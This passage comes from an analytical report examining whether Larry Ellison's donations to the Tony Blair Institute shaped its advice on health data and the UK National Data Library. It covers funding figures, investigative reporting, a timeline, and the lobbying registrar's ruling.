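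Oracle has said little in reply to its critics. It did not respond when Hetzner's magazine asked it to clarify the September remarks, and it did not immediately respond when Ma asked for comment a year later. Oracle and the Larry Ellison Foundation did not respond to Geoghegan and his colleagues for their investigation into TBI, although Agência Pública says in its version that Oracle declined to comment.

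## What the event shows about the Tony Blair Institute's independence

Thirteen days after Ellison told governments to unify their data, the Tony Blair Institute (TBI), which his foundation funds, published a report on the subject. Critics concluded that TBI gives governments advice that suits Oracle. TBI denies this, and the dates of its papers and Ellison's gifts rule out some versions of the charge.

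### Ellison's gifts

The Larry Ellison Foundation gave TBI $10 million in 2019 and committed another $20 million, according to McTague's (2023) profile of Blair for the British site UnHerd. By 2021 the gift had risen to $33 million, with a further $49 million planned. Geoghegan and Bulman put the total since 2021 at £257 million or more, including pledges. Agência Pública breaks this down in dollars as $130 million from 2021 to 2023 and $218 million pledged since then.

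TBI's turnover in 2023 was $145.3 million, while two well-known British think tanks, Policy Exchange and the Institute for Public Policy Research, had incomes of about £4.3 million each. TBI spends most of its money advising governments. It told McTague's readers, in effect, that donations and business partnerships let it do most of this work for free, so a government that takes its advice often isn't paying for it.

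Daniel Howden, director of the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, said on the podcast Computer Says Maybe in early 2026 that Ellison "almost entirely bankrolled" the Tony Blair Institute (TBI). That is an exaggeration. Ellison gave $130 million from 2021 to 2023, while TBI's turnover for 2021 and 2023 alone was $226 million, and UnHerd (2023) names Bill Gates and the Anne Wojcicki Foundation as other donors. Still, TBI would struggle to replace Ellison, who had been giving about $43 million a year. TBI's *Financial Statements and Reports for the Year Ending 31 December 2024* (2025) lists reserves of $33.1 million at the end of that year.

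### What the reporters found

For an investigation published in September 2025, the newsrooms Lighthouse Reports and Democracy for Sale interviewed 29 current and former TBI staff and obtained government documents under freedom of information law. Former staff said that TBI and Oracle were holding joint retreats by 2023, some at TBI's London headquarters. Awo Ablo, who came to sit on both organisations' boards, sometimes attended. Senior TBI staff also visited Oracle's headquarters in Texas, and one TBI employee's job was "scaling and managing" the partnership.

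The most serious allegations concern Africa. Former staff in Kenya said their work had shrunk to pushing Oracle's technology, and one recalled that officials there sarcastically called Ellison "Uncle Larry". A second Lighthouse reporter said on the podcast that TBI managers rejected a staff suggestion to use open-source software for a project, and that Oracle had publicly credited TBI with helping it secure a data-centre deal in Kenya. TBI offered "tech-related support" to one in five of the countries it worked in during 2020 and to more than four in five during 2022. The increase coincided with Ellison's larger gifts, but also with the pandemic, when many governments wanted digital vaccination records.

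Nearly all the staff who spoke did so anonymously. Many had signed non-disclosure agreements, and most people the reporters contacted did not reply at first, so those who talked may have been unhappier than those who stayed silent. Marvin Akuagwuagwu, a data analyst who gave his name, said senior colleagues had dismissed his warnings about power supply and cybersecurity in African countries. He was complaining more about TBI's enthusiasm for technology in general than about Oracle.

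The reporters also found a 2021 public tender in which Rwanda, where TBI had worked for years, complained of the "very high cost" of Oracle's support and licences and said it wanted to move to a cheaper system. The tender supports the concern among staff about tying governments to one supplier, though it does not show that TBI had led Rwanda to use Oracle.

The evidence about Britain is stronger because it comes largely from official documents. In a private meeting, Blair told Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, that there was "no other route to growth" than AI, and stressed the importance of the National Data Library. He also encouraged Kyle to meet the Ellison Institute of Technology, a for-profit research institute in Oxford that Ellison funds. In May 2025 Kyle told his officials to work with TBI on the library and sent them TBI's "initial scoping work".

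People also moved between TBI and the government. Tom Westgarth joined the small government team working on the AI Opportunities Action Plan while TBI paid his salary. Geoghegan and colleagues also report that Kirsty Innes, a former TBI director, became a special adviser in the technology department in September 2025. The government replied that it consults a "wide range of stakeholders". Beeban Kidron, an independent member of the House of Lords, asked whether TBI was "the trojan horse for American lobbying".

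The documents show that TBI had unusual access to the people planning the NDL. Blair does not recommend Oracle to a minister in any of the published extracts, although his suggestion that Kyle meet Ellison's research institute comes fairly close to promoting his donor's interests.

### TBI's health papers of 2024

The reporters also relied on two papers TBI had published the year before, and here they overstated their case. The first, *A New National Purpose* (May 2024), proposed "two radical actions" to give researchers easier access to health data. The second action was to create a National Data Trust, a company outside the NHS that would arrange access to anonymised records. The government and the NHS would own about 70% of it and private investors the rest. The trust "will not hold the actual data", which would stay with the bodies already responsible for it, but Geoghegan and Bulman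 describe the action as hosting all of the data outside the NHS.

The second paper, the Tony Blair Institute's *Preparing the NHS for the AI Era* (August 2024), proposed a digital health record for every citizen. Geoghegan and Bulman write that TBI found "good reasons" for building these records with an existing system run by Oracle. The paper uses that phrase about expanding any of the shared record systems that parts of England already used. Oracle's, with 9 million patients, is the smallest of the paper's three examples. The others run on software from Graphnet, with 17 million, and Patients Know Best, with 18 million. TBI did not pick a supplier. It also listed the drawbacks of expanding an existing system and recommended that the government compare this option with three others.

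TBI was less enthusiastic about the Federated Data Platform, which Palantir runs for the NHS. It called using the platform for direct patient care "a controversial option" and said progress had been slow, partly because of opposition from privacy groups. The reporters quote both remarks but leave out that TBI also blamed slow uptake by NHS bodies and thought the platform might work well for analysing the population's health risks.

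A less noticed passage in the August paper better supports the critics. TBI argued that part of each health record should be held centrally because AI models need a central store for training, and it criticised Palantir's platform for lacking one. This is closer to Ellison's position than TBI's later plan for the NDL is. But people outside TBI held similar views. Rory Collins, who runs UK Biobank, a research database on half a million volunteers, responded to the May paper by urging England to centralise its health data within the NHS, as he said Scotland and Wales had largely done.

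Geoghegan and Bulman also point out that TBI later recommended linking data from the NHS, the benefits ministry and the tax authority, all of which are Oracle clients. This is weak evidence because the British government has given Oracle hundreds of contracts, so almost any plan to link data across large departments would involve Oracle clients.

The May paper seems to have affected policy. Charlotte Refsum, TBI's health policy director, met a senior health official within two months of Labour's election victory in July 2024, and then had an official role in a working group on data and technology for the government's ten-year NHS plan. That plan included the Health Data Research Service, a single gateway to health data hosted by the medical charity Wellcome. The service clearly resembles TBI's proposal, although the government is providing most of the money and TBI had wanted private investors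 to own a share.

### TBI's defence

TBI told the reporters that it and Oracle were "two separate entities" that worked together to support some of the world's poorest countries, and that it did not advocate for the commercial interests of Oracle or any other technology company. It said it recommended technology because it believed in it, not because it worked with Oracle. It also said that governments alone chose their suppliers and that it took no part in procurement. Benedict Macon-Cooney, its chief policy strategist, had earlier said there was "no conflict of interest, and donations are ringfenced", meaning that TBI can spend a gift only on its agreed purpose. Blair takes no salary from the institute.

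TBI's publications support some of this. In its plan for the NDL, TBI rejected the central database Ellison wanted and warned against depending on one vendor, positions one would not expect in marketing for Oracle.

Blair argued for working with technology companies in the foreword to *Governing in the Age of AI: A New Model to Transform the State*, a report TBI published in May 2024 with the British AI company Faculty. He and his co-writer, a leader of a technology company, argue that AI could save the British state up to £40 billion a year, but that governments need computing power and expertise that private firms have. "None of this will be possible without working in partnership with the private sector", they write. They also say that governments should be willing to block AI systems that are not safe and explainable. The report names Oracle alongside Microsoft, Google and Amazon as providers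 of computing power, and would leave most choices between them to individual departments to encourage competition.

This is a good argument for governments to buy from technology companies, which few of TBI's critics would dispute, but it does not explain why an organisation that advises those governments should take so much money from a founder of one of the companies. Ringfencing the money helps only partly, because a manager who hopes for another gift still has a reason not to upset the donor. And a government that makes the final choice may still rely on its adviser to tell it what it needs and which products exist.

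### What the dates rule out

Blair had praised Ellison's approach to health data well before Dubai. In 2022 he recorded a video for Oracle about their "shared vision" of unified health records, with the data "stored in one place". Ellison had just bought the health-records company Cerner for almost $30 billion and planned a single national database of American health records. McTague says Blair endorsed the plan.

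| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Ellison's foundation gives TBI $10 million and commits $20 million more |
| 2021 | The foundation's gift rises to $33 million |
| 2022 | Blair records his video for Oracle |
| May 2024 | TBI proposes a National Data Trust for health data |
| June 2024 | Labour promises a National Data Library in its election manifesto |
| August 2024 | TBI proposes a digital health record for every citizen |
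| 12 February 2025 | Blair interviews Ellison in Dubai |
| 25 February 2025 | TBI publishes its plan for the National Data Library |
| May 2025 | Kyle tells officials to work with TBI on the library |

The Dubai conversation cannot have been the origin of TBI's policy or Labour's. Labour had promised the library eight months earlier, and TBI had been writing about a trust for NHS data for even longer. Computer Weekly's *Tony Blair Institute calls for creation of NHS Data Trust* describes a still earlier version, in a report by Blair and the former Conservative leader William Hague. Thirteen days is also too short a time to research and write a detailed plan with another think tank.

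TBI called NHS data "fragmented and underutilised" in May 2024, nine months before Ellison used the word "fragmented" on stage. Geoghegan and Bulman write that TBI's plan "echoed" Ellison by calling British data "fragmented", but if either was echoing the other, Ellison may have picked up the term from TBI.

Ellison's first known gift, however, precedes everything else in the table. He may have influenced TBI gradually, through years of funding and contact between the two staffs. The former employees describe something like this, with development experts leaving and technology becoming the focus of the work. Ellison would not have needed to give any instructions, because staff can work out for themselves what a donor likes.

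Alternatively, Ellison may have given money to TBI because Blair already agreed with him. Blair wanted to introduce identity cards when he was prime minister. Howden said on the podcast that Ellison called for an American national identity card after the attacks of September 2001 and offered to create the software for free. The two men posed together in Downing Street in 2003, when Ellison gave supplies to 40 specialist schools.

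Both accounts fit the same dates, so a timeline can't show which is right. TBI's support for joining up data is also weak evidence, because many people with no known tie to Ellison supported it too. The official review *Uniting the UK's Health Data* (November 2024) found that "the most powerful insights" come from linking different sources. Cases in which Oracle's interests conflicted with a client government's would be stronger evidence. The anonymous claims about rejected alternatives in Africa are evidence of this kind, but confirming them would require internal emails or project documents.

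Shared beliefs would not entirely clear TBI, however, because Ellison could affect policy without changing anyone's mind, by paying for Blair's views to reach far more ministers than opposing views do. Some campaigners worried about this before the Dubai summit. Keep Our NHS Public's *The Tony Blair Institute, AI and the future of the NHS* (2024) appeared in October, four months before the summit, amid concern that the new government was listening to New Labour figures who favoured a larger role for private companies.

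### The lobbying registrar's decision

The investigation and other press coverage led the official who oversees Britain's register of consultant lobbyists to write to TBI on 29 October 2025. The registrar asked in particular about a meeting with the investment minister on 29 January 2025, two weeks before the Dubai summit. TBI first replied that it was a not-for-profit organisation and did not lobby for others for payment. The registrar pointed out that the law has no exception for not-for-profits and asked whether anyone at the meeting was a paying client. TBI said nobody was.

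On 9 December the registrar concluded that TBI had not carried out unregistered consultant lobbying (Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists, *Summary of investigation*, 2025). The registrar based the decision on TBI's assurances, and the published summary mentions no check of TBI's accounts or correspondence.

The legal test is also narrow. Under a 2014 act, an organisation has to register if it communicates with a minister or a permanent secretary (the most senior civil servant in a department) on behalf of a client who pays it to do so. TBI would not have to register for urging ministers to build a data library that TBI itself wants, even if a donor who would benefit provides most of its funding. Refsum's meeting with a health official would not count either, because the official ranked below permanent secretary. The decision therefore clears TBI of a particular offence but gives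 little evidence of whether Ellison's money affects its advice.

### TBI's finances in 2026

TBI's turnover rose to $161.3 million in 2024, and it ran a pre-tax deficit of $1.2 million. These were still its latest accounts in September 2026, so there are no public figures yet for 2025, the year of the Dubai session. According to the published summary, a "diversified funding model" strengthens TBI's independence, but the summary doesn't give Ellison's share of the income. It also lists Blair as the company's only member, so no other member could outvote him on how close TBI should be to a donor.

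There is no public sign that Ellison changed his funding of TBI in 2026. Howden mentioned reports that Ellison had scaled back his pledges to the Ellison Institute of Technology, but that is a separate organisation.

TBI also takes money from other companies. *Tony Blair Institute's $25,000 corporate network "smells like cash for access"* (Amin and Geoghegan, September 2026) reported on internal documents about TBI's Global Network for Change, which companies pay at least $25,000 a year to join. TBI offered members "networking" at party conferences and a larger role in some of its policy work. The members included Microsoft and Amazon, which compete with Oracle in cloud services. Their fees make it harder to see TBI as working for Oracle alone, though they may also give TBI a reason to consider more companies' interests.

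Sue Hawley of the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption said the network "looks and smells like a cash for access scheme". TBI denied doing anything improper, said the arrangement was like any other event sponsorship, and said it had a "rigorous independence policy" and did not lobby for members. Two months earlier, the Ethics and Integrity Commission, a public advisory body, had recommended that the government disclose informal meetings at party conferences, which its regular publications on ministers' meetings leave out.

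A few days later, an unnamed source told the reporters that at least one company had paid £500,000 to join. Geoghegan (2026) recounts in *Tony's minor tantrum* that TBI refused to answer their questions about this. TBI accused them of a "partisan anti-TBI agenda" and said it would not engage with them further on the matter.
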